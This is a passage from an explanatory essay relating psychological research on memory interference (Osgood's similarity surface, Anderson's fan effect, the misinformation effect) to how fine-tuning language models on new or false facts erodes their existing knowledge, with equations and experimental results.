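The first bracket is the answer term, which determines how much the scores change and which countries' scores rise. The second is the key overlap, which determines which old facts are affected. Suppose a step on Bergadena raises the score of "Greece" for Bergadena by 0.10. If Bergadena's overlap with Milan is 0.71, the average for blended names, the same step raises the score of "Greece" for Milan by 0.071. A step of the same size on an identifier with an overlap of 0.45 would raise Milan's score by 0.045.

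The product has much the same structure as Osgood's surface. The new answer makes no difference if the keys don't overlap, but when the overlap is large, it does harm if it differs from the old answer and helps if it agrees. Kaplan and colleagues spread their invented places evenly over the world's countries, so nearly all the new answers were wrong for any given real city.

They also tested the answer side by replacing the real countries with blended country names or with identifiers. A million facts about places with name-like labels lowered the score by 38 points with either real or blended countries, and by 41 with identifiers. A million facts about places with random identifiers lowered it by 4 points in all three cases. The experiment changed the type of answer, not how close each wrong country was to the right one, so it doesn't quite test Osgood's claim that similar responses interfere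 less.

The remaining step is to add up thousands of these pushes. Part of the total is a direct push towards the new answers, which under the researchers' assumptions stays bounded as facts accumulate and fades as the model learns them. The rest arises because answer directions aren't perfectly perpendicular, so a push towards "Greece" also moves "Spain" and "Norway" slightly, up or down. These sideways pushes largely cancel, and what remains grows with the square root of their number. Ten thousand of them add up to about a hundred times one push. The result is a rule in which the chance of forgetting an old fact depends, approximately, on a single ratio:

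$$r_h = \frac{m_h\,\sqrt{d}}{\eta\,\sqrt{S_h}} \qquad\qquad S_h = \sum_{j} \big(k_{x_j}^{\top} k_{x_h}\big)^2$$

The lower the ratio $r_h$, the more likely the model is to forget the fact. The margin $m_h$ is how far the right answer is ahead of the strongest wrong answer before fine-tuning, $S_h$ is the accumulated squared overlap with all the new subjects, and $d$ is the number of dimensions in a key. Forgetting should therefore increase with the learning rate, the number of new facts and their similarity to the old one, and decrease with the margin and the number of dimensions.

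The margin matters roughly as the rule predicts. In the original experiment with real facts, the smallest model's accuracy on "maybe known" facts fell 21 points, from 64% to 43%, while its accuracy on "highly known" facts fell 13 points. The larger models showed a similar difference. "Weakly known" facts didn't fit the pattern. Accuracy on them started at about 15% and dropped to 4 or 5% when the model trained only on facts it already knew, but stayed near 14% when the training data included new ones, so interference from new facts didn't cause the drop.

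### Where the arithmetic breaks down

For a fixed number of new facts, the rule's predictions rise in the same order as the losses across the four kinds of name. If every overlap equals the reported mean, 10,000 facts give $\sqrt{S_h} = 100 \times \text{cosine}$, which is 45 for identifiers, then 58, 64 and 71 for blended names.

The rule can fail when the number of facts changes too. A million identifiers give $\sqrt{S_h} = 1000 \times 0.45 = 450$, more than six times the value for 10,000 blended names, so the rule predicts that the identifiers do far more harm. In the experiment, the identifiers caused a loss of at most about 4 points, while the 10,000 names caused a loss of 10.3. Using mean cosines in place of mean squares can't explain this error, because 10,000 blended names would reach only 100 even if every one had a perfect overlap of 1 with every real city.

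Kaplan and colleagues say identifiers are harmless because their accumulated overlap grows slowly. But with the cosines they report, it grows about 40% as fast as the overlap for blended names. The rule would get the comparison right only if identifiers had less than a tenth of the overlap that blended names have.

The researchers call their account qualitative and claim only that it predicts orderings, not amounts. This fairly describes how the rule handles one change at a time, but with raw cosines the rule gets the ordering of a million identifiers and 10,000 names wrong. They also argue that the layer the keys are read from doesn't matter, because the prediction depends only on the ranking of overlaps. This holds only when the number of facts is fixed, because the sizes of the cosines also matter when that number varies.

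A likely cause is that the raw cosines include a component that all the representations share, such as one for being the subject of a question. The derivation assumes that each new fact has a different answer, but in the experiment the same countries recurred in roughly equal numbers. Once the model has learned how common each country is, the updates that act through the shared component should cancel, and only the differences between keys would still do harm. Subtracting a shared 0.42 or more from each cosine would put the identifiers below the names. Removing the average representation before computing the overlaps would be an easy way to test this conjecture.

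The rule also assumes that the keys stay fixed while the store changes, but they did not. At a middle layer, the representations of real places shifted by about 5% during the first pass through the data, whatever the new names were. With identifiers the shift stayed at about that level, but with blended names it reached 11%. The real places moved away from the invented ones. Some of the forgetting may therefore come from changes to the keys, which the equations leave out.

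These problems matter less for comparing beliefs within one training set than for comparing training sets of very different sizes. Within one training set, the learning rate, the number of new facts and the dimension are the same for every belief, so the rule reduces to the ratio of margin to typical overlap. Suppose one city has a margin of 4 and a typical overlap of 0.7 with the new names, and another has a margin of 2 and an overlap of 0.5. The ratios are 5.7 and 4, so the second city is at greater risk even though it resembles the new names less.

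### Is moderate similarity the most harmful?

The losses in the invented-city experiment rise steadily with similarity, with no sign of the low point in recall that Skaggs and Robinson expected at moderate similarity. In 2020, however, Vinay Ramasesh and colleagues trained other neural networks on one image-recognition task after another and found the most forgetting when the tasks were moderately similar. Lee, Goldt and Saxe (2021), in *Continual Learning in the Teacher-Student Setup*, reproduced the result in two-layer networks, then studied it in a setting where they could control the similarity exactly.

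The researchers trained a small "student" network to imitate one fixed "teacher" network and then another. They measured the similarity of the two tasks as the cosine between the teachers' input weights. When the student moved to the second teacher, it kept its first layer but received new output weights, and the researchers saved the old ones to test what it remembered of the first task. It forgot most when the similarity was intermediate. *Maslow's Hammer for Catastrophic Forgetting* (2022) explains this as a trade-off between reusing hidden units and activating new ones. A network reuses its old units when the new task resembles the old one, which is harmless if both tasks use those units in the same way. If the new task is very different, the network uses other units and leaves the old ones unchanged. At intermediate similarity, it reuses the old units but changes them, so it forgets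 more of the first task.

Forgetting does not always peak at intermediate similarity. *The Joint Effect of Task Similarity and Overparameterization on Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) finds this peak in a mathematical model with suitably many spare weights, but when the model has barely enough weights, the most dissimilar tasks cause the most forgetting. Forgetting also increased as tasks became less similar in the experiments of *Formalizing Forgetting* (2026), where similar tasks shared categories and so gave the network more practice on part of the old task. *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found no statistically significant effect of similarity on its own.

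*Humans and neural networks show similar patterns of transfer and interference* (Holton, Braun and colleagues, 2025) also tested people and networks on the same task. First, 305 people learned where six plants grow on a circular dial in summer and in winter. The winter position was always a fixed angle from the summer one, for example 120° clockwise. People then learned six new plants, for which the angle was the same as before, or differed from it by 30° ("near") or 180° ("far"). Finally, they went back to the first six plants, without feedback on the winter positions. The researchers trained a small network on each person's sequence of trials.

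People and networks both did better at first on the new plants when the new angle was near the old one, but this similarity caused interference later. When tested again on the original plants, networks in the near condition used the new angle, while those in the far condition returned to the old one. People showed a weaker version of this pattern, with a probability of using the new angle that was 8 to 31 percentage points higher in the near condition (95% confidence interval). This difference measures how often people used the wrong rule, not the size of the resulting error, which was 30° in the near condition and 180° in the far condition.

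The networks' internal representations suggest why. After learning near rules, a network represented both sets of plants in a shared part of its activity, whereas after learning far rules, it formed a separate one. *The effects of task similarity during representation learning* describes a related result, in which two tasks interfered in a network when their dimensions were similar but not identical, but not when the dimensions were unrelated.

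People also differed in how they learned. Some applied one rule to everything, which helped them with new plants but led to more interference. Others kept the tasks apart, transferred less and remembered the individual plants better. Holton and colleagues reproduced both types by changing how large a network's weights were at the start of training, so predicting the outcome requires some knowledge of the learner as well as of how similar the tasks are.

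Osgood's distinction between cues and responses helps explain why loss peaks and then falls as similarity increases in some experiments but rises steadily in others. When researchers make two whole tasks more alike, both the cues and the responses converge, until the tasks are the same and no longer conflict. Kaplan and colleagues assigned countries to invented cities at random, so a name could be arbitrarily similar to "Milan" without its country becoming any more likely to be Italy. The conflict therefore remains, and the loss does not fall again. At the limit, the new fact assigns Milan itself to a different country, which is the A–B, A–C design again.

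The student network of Lee and colleagues also used separate output weights for each task, so if two tasks needed identical features, it could learn the second without disturbing the first. A language model lacks this advantage because it uses the same output weights to name the countries of Milan and Bergadena. Lee and colleagues also cite work by Doan and others in which forgetting grew with similarity in networks whose first layer hardly changes during training. Such a layer is close to the fixed keys assumed in the associative-memory account.

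If this is right, the experiments with invented cities probably overstate how much true new facts damage existing beliefs. Real towns with Italian-sounding names are mostly in Italy, so learning about one should do little damage to a model's belief about where Milan is, and may even reinforce it. The beliefs at risk would be those about exceptions, such as a city whose name sounds like it belongs to another country, and those that resemble false claims in the new data.

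### Remedies as evidence about the cause

Kaplan and colleagues also tried to prevent the loss, and the methods that worked provide some evidence about its cause. Self-distillation was the most effective way to learn new facts without losing old ones. *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) defines it as a model learning from a teacher that is the same model, an earlier version of it, or the same model with a different input. Unlike replaying old material, it needs no data from the original training.

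Here the researchers trained the model for one pass on facts it already knew, so that it learned the question format, and froze a copy. They then trained the model on the full mixture with an extra term in the loss:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{distill}}$$

The second term grows as the model's token probabilities move away from the frozen copy's. The penalty applies only to the training examples, which don't include Milan. The table compares the result with methods that restrict the weights directly.

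| Method | Accuracy on held-out known facts | New facts learned |
|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 78.0% | 94.6% |
| Penalty for moving any weight away from an earlier copy | 80.9% | 94.9% |
| Larger penalty for weights that matter to known facts | 82.6% | 94.8% |
| Training a small set of added weights (LoRA) | 83.4% | 94.8% |
| Self-distillation | 90.8% | 93.4% |
| Training the attention layers only | 93.1% | 1.0% |

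With self-distillation, accuracy on held-out facts ended about 2 points below its peak, compared with 15 points under standard fine-tuning. Penalising weight movement worked less well, which suggests that the distance the weights moved was not the only problem. In the associative-memory account, the harm comes from changes in the scores of competing answers. A penalty on probabilities restrains those changes, while a penalty on the weights treats a change that affects Milan the same as one that affects nothing.

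A more specific test supports this. Applying the penalty to only the frozen copy's 76 most probable tokens at each position worked almost as well as applying it to the whole vocabulary, while applying it to 76 random tokens worked no better than standard fine-tuning. The benefit therefore comes mostly from the plausible tokens, which for a question about a city are presumably other countries. Self-distillation also stopped the representations of real places from drifting beyond the initial 5%, so its success doesn't show whether the main damage is to the keys or to the store.

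A different kind of remedy is to train only the attention layers, which move information between positions in the text. The model still learned the question format and kept its old facts, but learned almost none of the new ones. Training only the feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, gave nearly the same results as standard fine-tuning. When the researchers trained smaller parts of the feed-forward layers, the model learned 9% of the new facts in one case and 24% in another, with held-out accuracy of 92% and 88% respectively. Forgetting was therefore more closely related to how many new facts the model learned than to which layers were trained. However, the researchers write in one appendix that training all the attention weights together fails to protect old facts. This contradicts the 93.1% in their results, so the protection may be less dependable than that figure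 suggests.

All of these experiments trained models on short factual questions, half of them new to the model or entirely invented. Ordinary instruction data contain facts only incidentally. When Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned the smallest model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a public set of instructions and responses, its accuracy on known facts rose from 82.1% to 86.9%, then fell to 79.5%. This 7.4-point drop from the peak was about half the drop they saw with the factual questions. Self-distillation reduced it to 1.7 points and attention-only training to 0.9. The test had only 229 questions, so 7.4 points is about 17 questions, and the model ended with about six fewer correct answers than it had before fine-tuning.

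## False facts about Napoleon: how many facts share a subject

Kaplan and colleagues taught their models one fact about each invented city and nothing new about real ones. Fine-tuning data can also contain several new claims about a subject the model already knows, such as Napoleon. In 1974, John Anderson reported that the number of facts that share a subject affects how quickly people can confirm any one of them. Psychologists call this the fan effect because a subject's facts fan out from it when memory is drawn as a network.

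### Where are the lawyers?

People in Anderson's experiment memorised 26 sentences such as "A lawyer is in the park". Each person and each place appeared in one, two or three of the sentences. Participants practised with questions like "Where are the lawyers?" until they could recall everything. They then saw sentences on a screen and pressed a key to show whether they had studied each one. The sentences they hadn't studied recombined people and places from the list, so participants couldn't reject them by spotting an unfamiliar word.

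Anderson (1983) reports in *Retrieval of Information from Long-Term Memory* that people took 1.17 seconds on average to accept a true sentence if its place had appeared once, and 1.25 seconds if the place had appeared three times. They took 1.36 seconds when both the person and the place had appeared three times. Rejecting false sentences took about a tenth of a second longer, and those times also rose when the person or place had appeared in more sentences. Participants made few errors and typically corrected themselves as soon as they pressed the wrong key, so they had not forgotten the facts.

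Anderson's explanation is that reading "lawyer" activates the concept in memory, and the activation spreads along its links to the facts about lawyers. Each concept has a limited amount of activation to pass on, so the more links it has, the less each fact receives. A person recognises a sentence once enough activation from "lawyer" and "park" has reached the same fact.

The theory of cognition that he built on this work, ACT-R, puts the idea into three equations:

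$$A_i = B_i + \sum_j W_j S_{ji} \qquad\qquad S_{ji} = S - \ln(\text{fan}_j) \qquad\qquad T = I + F e^{-A_i}$$

The activation $A_i$ of fact $i$ is a base level $B_i$, which grows with practice, plus a contribution from each cue $j$ in the test sentence. $W_j$ is the attention given to cue $j$, and $S_{ji}$ is the strength of the association between the cue and the fact. This strength falls as the cue's fan rises. $T$ is the response time, which includes the time $I$ taken to read the sentence and press the key. $F$ sets the time scale of retrieval.

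In 1999, Anderson and Lynne Reder fitted these equations to the 1974 data, with $I$ = 845 milliseconds, $F$ = 613 milliseconds, $S$ = 1.45 and a weight of one third each for the person and the place. With the base level set to zero, a sentence whose person and place each have a fan of one has an activation of 2 × 1.45/3 = 0.97, which predicts a response time of 1.08 seconds. If each has a fan of three, the activation is 2 × (1.45 − 1.10)/3 = 0.23 and the predicted time is 1.33 seconds, close to the 1.36 seconds that Anderson observed.

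Because of the logarithm, each additional fact slows retrieval less than the one before. If a person knows one fact about someone, learning four more raises the fan from 1 to 5 and multiplies the retrieval part of the response time by 1.71. If they already know fifty, learning four more raises the fan from 50 to 54 and multiplies that part by only 1.03. So even a theory designed to explain the fan effect doesn't imply that new facts do the most harm to knowledge about famous subjects.

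### George Washington wrote Tom Sawyer

Anderson's participants knew nothing about the lawyer before the experiment, whereas a model has already been trained on many facts about Napoleon before fine-tuning. *Interference with Real World Knowledge* (Lewis and Anderson, 1976) tested whether learning new facts slows people's access to things they have known for years, so it is probably the closest human experiment to fine-tuning a model on falsehoods.

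They chose 20 public figures, including Napoleon, George Washington and Fidel Castro, and two well-known facts about each. They attached some of these facts to the wrong people to produce 40 false ones, such as "George Washington wrote Tom Sawyer" and "Napoleon Bonaparte was from India". Each figure had between zero and four false facts, assigned at random.

Twenty-six women took part, and the researchers excluded three who made too many errors. The researchers told participants that the false facts described a fantasy world. Participants read each fact three times and wrote a short continuation each time. They could add details or reconcile the fact with what they knew. In the test, they had to answer "true" if a sentence was true in either the real world or the fantasy world, and "false" otherwise.

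The more fantasy facts participants had studied about someone, the longer they took to confirm a true fact about that person. They also tended to make more errors, so they weren't just trading speed for accuracy. When the number of fantasy facts studied about a person was the same, participants still confirmed true facts faster than fantasy facts.

The slowing was smaller when the fantasy material had applied the true fact's wording to someone else. Lewis and Anderson suggest that someone who reads that George Washington wrote *Tom Sawyer* may think of Mark Twain, and so rehearse the true fact. That was more likely for figures who appeared often in the study material. If they are right, false training material can sometimes strengthen a true memory by reminding people of it.

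The slowing has two possible explanations. People may store real and fantasy facts together, so that the fantasy facts take some of the activation. Or people may store the two kinds of fact separately but sometimes search the fantasy facts first, which takes longer when there are more of them.

Lewis and Anderson ran another experiment with 30 women to separate these explanations. Before each block of questions, they told participants whether it would contain only real facts, only fantasy facts or both. Participants who kept the two kinds of fact apart should have been able to ignore the fantasy facts in a real-only block. But in that block, 21 of the 30 were slower on true facts about people with four fantasy facts than on true facts about people with none. The evidence is modest, since the difference was barely significant in the real-only block and not significant in the mixed block.

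The average times appear only in graphs, but the models that Lewis and Anderson fitted to them show roughly how large the slowing was. In the model with a shared store, the time to confirm a true fact is:

$$T = K + \frac{a}{x}\left(p + \frac{m}{2}\right)$$

Here $m$ is the number of fantasy facts about the person, $x$ is the strength of the true fact being tested, and $p$ is the total strength of what people already knew about that person. $K$ is the time taken by everything except the search, and $a$ sets the time scale. If a fantasy fact has a strength of 1, the best-fitting values are $x$ = 2.4, $p$ = 4.8 and $a$ = 120 milliseconds. Each fantasy fact therefore adds 25 milliseconds. In the block with only real facts, where $K$ is 1,112 milliseconds, four fantasy facts raise the predicted time by 7%, from 1,352 to 1,452 milliseconds.

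The separate-store model predicts a delay of only about 12 milliseconds in that block, because in its best fit, people start in the right store 96% of the time. It explained 91% of the variation in the average times, compared with 98% for the shared-store model. But the shared-store model had twelve adjustable values rather than nine, and some of the twelve were strange. For example, two tested facts with a strength of 2.4 each account for the whole of $p$, as if people knew nothing else about Napoleon. Lewis and Anderson concluded that their data did not rule out some form of separate storage.

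Participants also studied some fantasy facts twice as often as others, and this had no detectable effect on the true facts. That is weak evidence that repetition is harmless, because the effect may have been too small to detect. By the fitted values, the extra study should have added only 30 milliseconds for a person with four fantasy facts, and the standard error of each average was 56 milliseconds.

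Fine-tuning on falsehoods differs from this experiment in two important ways. First, participants knew that the new facts were fiction, whereas ordinary fine-tuning trains a model to assert them as true. Second, participants mostly still remembered the true facts but took longer to confirm them, whereas a language model does the same amount of computation for each token however well it has learned the answer. The nearest equivalent of a slower answer is therefore a less probable one. This is more dangerous, because if the right answer keeps losing probability, the model will eventually give a wrong one instead.

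When people have learned the facts less thoroughly, a larger fan also lowers their accuracy. In *The Interference Gap*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) showed 112 people 60 sentences about people and places for five seconds each. Participants' recognition accuracy was 91% for a fan of one, 82% for two and 72% for four.

### Why experts aren't slow

Learning more facts about a subject doesn't always slow recall of the others. If it did, experts would be the slowest people to answer questions about their own subject. Anderson found that people took 2.16 seconds to confirm that Ted Kennedy was a senator and 2.50 seconds for Birch Bayh, a less famous senator at the time, although they surely knew more about Kennedy. The two sentences differ in many ways, but later experiments with better controls found the same result.

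A fact's share of the activation depends on its strength relative to the other facts about the subject. Anderson had people study one fact about a person three times as often as each of three others, so that it made up half of the practice on that person. They recognised it about as quickly as one of two equally practised facts about someone else, so it made little difference whether the other half of the practice went to one fact or three.

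Practice also reduces the fan effect. In another of Anderson's experiments, people saw the same sentences 24 times a day, five days a week, for five weeks. Response times for sentences with and without shared words fell along curves that approach the same limit of 0.36 seconds, so the difference should disappear with enough practice. Anderson concluded that practice increases how much activation a concept can spread. Most people have heard that Napoleon was French far more often than anyone sees a sentence in a laboratory, and over many years.

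Existing knowledge also changes how people learn new facts. Anderson (1981), in *Effects of prior knowledge on memory for new information*, taught people some facts about invented individuals and then taught them more. People learned these new facts faster than facts about individuals they knew nothing about. They retrieved the new facts more slowly, but the number of new facts affected retrieval less.

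### Facts that belong together

The facts in these experiments had little to do with each other. In 1978 Edward Smith, Nancy Adams and Dennis Schorr taught people that Marty produced a sour note and realised that his seam was split. Adding a third fact, that Marty painted an old barn, slowed recognition of the first two, as the fan effect predicts. Recognition did not slow when the third fact was that Marty played damaged bagpipes, because this turned the three sentences into one story.

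Reder and Anderson suspected that people were judging whether a sentence fit what they had learned, which is easier than remembering the sentence itself. For example, a person who remembers that the doctor took a train can accept "The doctor heard the conductor" because it fits. To test this, they changed the false sentences. When the false sentences were about something unrelated, such as doing the laundry, the number of facts within a theme had no effect. When they were also about trains, people had to remember exactly what they had read, and the fan effect returned. In both cases, people were slower if they had learned two themes about the doctor instead of one, but the number of facts in the other theme made no difference.

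Reder and Brian Ross later asked people directly whether a sentence was consistent with what they had studied, and people answered faster when they had studied more facts on the theme. *Memory search without interference* found that recognition also got faster as the number of facts about a subject rose, provided the facts were causally linked. This study followed Reder and Anderson's procedure, which makes it harder to attribute the whole benefit of integration to people judging whether a sentence fits the theme instead of recalling it.

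Gabriel Radvansky offers another explanation, that people build a mental model of each situation and facts that fit into the same situation don't compete. A potted palm, a bench and a clock in one high school can form a single situation, whereas a potted palm in three buildings requires three. Radvansky (1992), in *Recognition, Recall, and Mental Models*, found that people organise such facts by location, but organise facts about people in small places by person, presumably because a small place rarely holds several people at once. ACT-R can fit this pattern by giving some cues more weight than others, but Radvansky (1999), in *The Fan Effect*, argues that situation models explain a wider range of results.

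People can also keep new material apart from what they already know. George Potts, Mark St. John and Donald Kirson reported in 1989 that people recognised new information from a story faster when the surrounding test items came from the same story. This suggests that they stored it with the story, not with their general knowledge. But Lewis and Anderson's participants knew which facts were fantasy and still became slower to recognise true ones, so this separation can protect older facts only to a limited extent.

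For fine-tuning, these findings suggest that the number of false sentences about Napoleon matters less than whether they fit together. A consistent false biography might act like a single additional theme, whereas the same number of unrelated false claims would each compete with the truth separately. However, someone who accepts statements because they fit with integrated knowledge will also accept false statements that fit. The documents used in synthetic document fine-tuning are well suited to making a falsehood fit because they are detailed and consistent.

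### Fan effects in a prompt

Cao, Schooler and Zafarani (2025), in *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models*, ran a version of Anderson's experiment on GPT-4.1, with the facts in the prompt. The model read 32 sentences about people and places and then judged whether test sentences were old or new. It was right 99.1% of the time when each person and place appeared once, and 91.5% when each appeared twice.

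To find out where the errors came from, they repeated the experiment with made-up objects and locations and a fan of up to 20. They measured the model's evidence that a pair $q$ was old from the probabilities of its two possible answers:

$$a(q) = \log \frac{P(\text{old} \mid q)}{P(\text{new} \mid q)}$$

A positive value means that the model favours "old".

| | Fan of 1 | Fan of 20 |
|---|---|---|
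| Studied pairs the model accepted | 97.0% | 98.8% |
| False pairs the model accepted | 16.9% | 52.5% |
| Mean evidence for studied pairs | 6.6 | 8.3 |
| Mean evidence for false pairs | −4.7 | 0 |

The model became worse at rejecting new combinations of familiar names, but it did not forget what it was trained on. ACT-R instead predicts that the evidence for a studied pair should weaken as its cues gain more links.

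Cao and colleagues say the result fits global-matching theories better. In these theories, a person judges how familiar something is by comparing it with everything in memory at once and adding up the matches. "The lawyer is in the church" partly matches every sentence about a lawyer and every sentence about a church, so it feels more familiar as those sentences accumulate, even if the person never saw that exact sentence. Cao and colleagues have not yet fitted the two theories to the data and compared them, so this remains an interpretation.

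Experiments on people gave mixed results. Cao and colleagues cite one by Reder and Ross in which people accepted 9% of false sentences when the fan was one and 22% when it was four, while their acceptance of studied sentences didn't change consistently. In an older experiment by Wayne Wickelgren and Albert Corbett, people accepted more false pairs as the fan rose from one to two, but their acceptance of studied pairs fell from 98% to 90%.

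The results for the highest fans need some caution because the design, as described, doesn't provide enough false pairs. Cao and colleagues describe 20 objects and 20 locations at each level. With a fan of 20, the studied facts use all 400 possible pairs, leaving none for false ones. With a fan of 12, 160 pairs are left, but the test needs 240. Either the false pairs included names from other levels or the description is incomplete. The increase already appears at a fan of three, where this problem doesn't arise, so the direction of the result is more reliable than the 52.5%.

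Roberts, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Recall Uncertainty is Modulated by the Fan Effect*, found a related effect of knowledge from pretraining. They gave models a list of birds, for example, and asked whether a particular bird was on it. Two models, Mistral and SOLAR, were less confident that a bird was absent if it was a typical one, like a robin. They found no such effect when the bird was on the list. Four other models showed no significant effect, although Llama 3 had a slight tendency in the same direction.

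Roberts and colleagues treat the fan effect as a special case of typicality, but typicality differs from the number of facts about a subject. "Robin" is also a more common word than "condor", and a robin resembles more of the other birds on the list. Still, both they and Cao and colleagues found that the difficulty was in rejecting what was absent rather than recognising what was present.

Guo and colleagues also tested systems that search a separate collection of documents. The accuracy of one standard system fell from 94% with a fan of one to 58% with a fan of four, a steeper decline than in people. But the systems searched with only a person's name, while people saw the whole sentence. When four sentences are about the same person, the name alone doesn't identify the right one, so the comparison exaggerates the difference between people and machines.

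These experiments show that many facts about one subject can confuse a model while it reads them. None of them changed a model's weights, so they don't show whether training on those facts damages older beliefs about the subject.

### New facts in the weights

No published experiment appears to vary only the number of new facts about a known subject and measure what happens to the model's older beliefs about it. Kaplan and colleagues and O'Neill and colleagues used invented subjects, so the model had no older facts about them to lose. Palit and colleagues saw a collapse in the group that shared no details with the new people. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that sharing details is always harmful, but they did not vary how many new facts the model learned about any one person.

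Work on knowledge overshadowing comes closer. Yuji Zhang and colleagues used this term in 2025 for errors in which a common association crowds out a rarer one that shares part of the same prompt. They found that the error rate rises in proportion to the logarithm of the ratio between the two associations' frequencies. This resembles Anderson's result on relative practice, and it implies that training on a false claim about Napoleon does more harm the more often the claim appears relative to the true one. But the ratio measures how often associations occur, not how many different facts share a subject, and a model could see one false claim a thousand times or a thousand false claims once each.

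Theories of human memory still make predictions, though they disagree about famous subjects. Suppose a model knows two true facts equally well, one about Napoleon and one about an obscure general, and then learns four false facts about each man. In Lewis and Anderson's formula, the interference from a new fact depends on the strength of the fact being tested but not on how much else a person knows about the subject, so the false facts interfere equally with both true facts. The later ACT-R equations use a logarithm and predict much more interference with the fact about the general.

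In practice the two facts are unlikely to be equally strong, since a model's training text mentions Napoleon far more often. Both versions of the theory therefore suggest that a model's central beliefs about Napoleon are fairly safe, and that weakly learned details, such as the name of one of his generals' horses, are at greater risk. The results with real cities support this, since "maybe known" facts were damaged more than "highly known" ones. So a large fan is a poor warning sign by itself. It would be more useful to know how strong each belief is compared with the new claims about the same subject.

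Global matching suggests a different kind of damage. After training on many false claims about Napoleon, a model might still say that he was French, but also agree more readily that he was a swimmer, even though that claim wasn't in the training data. A test that asks only for true facts would miss this. To detect it, researchers would have to ask about false claims that weren't in the training data, and compare the answers with those about people the data don't mention.

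Even if true beliefs about Napoleon got worse as the number of new facts about him grew, that would not establish a fan effect. In the associative-memory account, questions about Napoleon's nationality and profession have similar keys because they share a subject. Each new fact about his profession therefore disturbs the answer about his nationality a little, and more new facts disturb it more. This overlap between keys would produce the same curve even if the facts did not share a limited amount of activation.

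In ACT-R, everything a person already knows about Napoleon competes for activation, whereas under the overlap rule, only the new facts and the margin of the old belief matter. Comparing famous subjects with obscure ones doesn't show which explanation is right, because beliefs about famous subjects are also stronger, and those subjects may have more distinctive representations. An experiment would have to vary the number of older facts while keeping their strength and the key overlap the same.

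## Misled eyewitnesses: whether the old belief is erased or hidden

Lewis and Anderson told their participants that the new claims about Napoleon were fiction. Witnesses to an accident usually get no such warning when someone mentions a wrong detail, and they may later report that detail as something they saw. Psychologists call this the misinformation effect and have argued for decades about whether it destroys the original memory or only makes it harder to reach. The same question arises when a fine-tuned model starts giving a false answer.

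### A stop sign becomes a yield sign

Loftus, Miller and Burns (1978), in *Semantic Integration of Verbal Information into a Visual Memory*, showed 195 students 30 slides in which a red Datsun turns right at an intersection and knocks down a pedestrian. Half of the students saw a stop sign at the intersection, and half saw a yield sign. They then answered 20 questions, one of which asked whether another car had passed the Datsun "while it was stopped at the stop sign". For about half of the students, this question named the wrong sign. After spending 20 minutes on an unrelated story, the students looked at pairs of slides and tried to pick the one they had seen before.

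When the question had named the right sign, 75% chose correctly, but only 41% did when it had named the wrong one, which is worse than guessing. This comparison overstates the harm, because naming the right sign helps people choose correctly. In another of their experiments, with different slides, people were right 71% of the time if a text didn't mention the object they were tested on and 55% if it named the wrong one.

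The researchers tested two other explanations for the wrong choices. The first was that the students had never noticed the sign. The researchers showed the slides to 90 other students and had them fill in a diagram of the scene, and 45% drew or named the right sign. The second was that the students remembered the sign but went along with the question. After the test, the researchers told another group that the question might have assumed a particular sign, and asked them which sign they had seen and which one the question had mentioned. Of the 17 misled students who had chosen the wrong slide, only two got both right.

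The misleading question did more harm when it came just before the test (31.5% correct) than straight after the slides (46% correct). Loftus and colleagues suggest that weaker memories are easier to alter. Similarly, fine-tuning does more damage to a model's "maybe known" facts. But the researchers acknowledged that they couldn't tell from their data whether the new information changes the old memory or competes with it.

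### Taking the false answer off the test

In 1985 Michael McCloskey and Maria Zaragoza argued that this kind of test could show an effect even if the false information did nothing to memory. In their experiments, people saw slides of a maintenance man with a hammer and then read a text that called it a screwdriver. Loftus and Hoffman (1989) explain that a person who later reports a screwdriver may remember both tools but trust the text more, or may remember neither and guess.

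Suppose 40 people out of 100 remember the hammer. If the text doesn't mislead anyone, the other 60 guess between hammer and screwdriver, 30 of them guess right, and the group scores 70%. If the text mentions a screwdriver, those 60 have no memory that contradicts it. If they all choose the screwdriver, the score drops to 40%, even though the text didn't make anyone forget the hammer.

McCloskey and Zaragoza's modified test offers the hammer and a new item, such as a wrench. The text never mentioned a wrench, so people who don't remember the hammer guess correctly at the same rate in both groups. If the misleading text leaves memory intact, both groups score 70%. A lower score after misleading text would mean that the text had damaged the memory or blocked access to it. McCloskey and Zaragoza found no significant difference between the groups in six experiments.

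In the modified test, though, guessing hides half of any damage to memory. If the text makes 10 of the 40 people forget the hammer, five of them will still choose it by luck, so the score falls by only 5 points. *Fate of memory* (1985), a reply from Loftus's side, accepted that choosing the suggested item is hard to interpret, but the argument about whether memory is damaged continued.

*Recognition performance level and the magnitude of the misinformation effect* (Payne, Toglia and Anastasi, 1994) combined 44 comparisons that used the modified test. Only 14 had found a significant effect individually, but overall, misled people averaged 71.7% correct and people who weren't misled averaged 75.8%. Allowing for lucky guesses, that gap implies that the misinformation left about 8% of people unable to use a memory they could otherwise have used. In the paper's data, the gap averages about 7 points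 when at least a day passed before the test, and less than 3 points when everything happened in one session. The delay may not be the only reason for this difference, because memory for the original items was also better in the experiments with longer delays. Payne and colleagues point out that researchers may have left some results unpublished in which misled people did better, so the true gap could be smaller.

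Other kinds of test also point to some impairment. In 1989 Robert Belli asked people yes-or-no questions about one item at a time, and misled people were worse at confirming the item they had seen. In *Memory impairment and source misattribution in postevent misinformation experiments* (1994), Belli, Lindsay and colleagues used Barnes and Underwood's method of allowing both answers. They warned people that the text was partly wrong and asked them to write down every detail they remembered from both the slides and the text. People recalled 47% of the original details that the text had described only vaguely, and 37% of those it had contradicted.

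Guessing could explain part of that difference, so in a later experiment with 288 students, the researchers left half of the items out of each person's slides to measure how often people guessed them. People still remembered contradicted details less well, although one of the two statistical tests was borderline. Seeing the original item did not make people worse at remembering the false one. Belli and colleagues suggest this was because the false details were much easier to recall (71%, against 32% for the originals).

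### Remembering the content but not the source

People can also remember what they read but forget that they read it. Psychologists call working out where a memory came from "source monitoring". Belli and colleagues tested it by asking 77 high school students separately what the slides had shown and what the text had said. The students knew that the text contained errors. They recalled the false details 103 times, and in 33 of those cases they said they had seen the detail in the slides. In most of those 33 cases, they also remembered reading it.

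A witness who saw a hammer but was later told it was a screwdriver may mistakenly remember seeing the screwdriver. Their memory of the hammer may still be intact, and a good reminder of where they learned about the screwdriver could correct the error. A model has less information for correcting such errors after ordinary fine-tuning, because a weight update doesn't record which document it came from. The model can use signs of credibility only if they are in the text.

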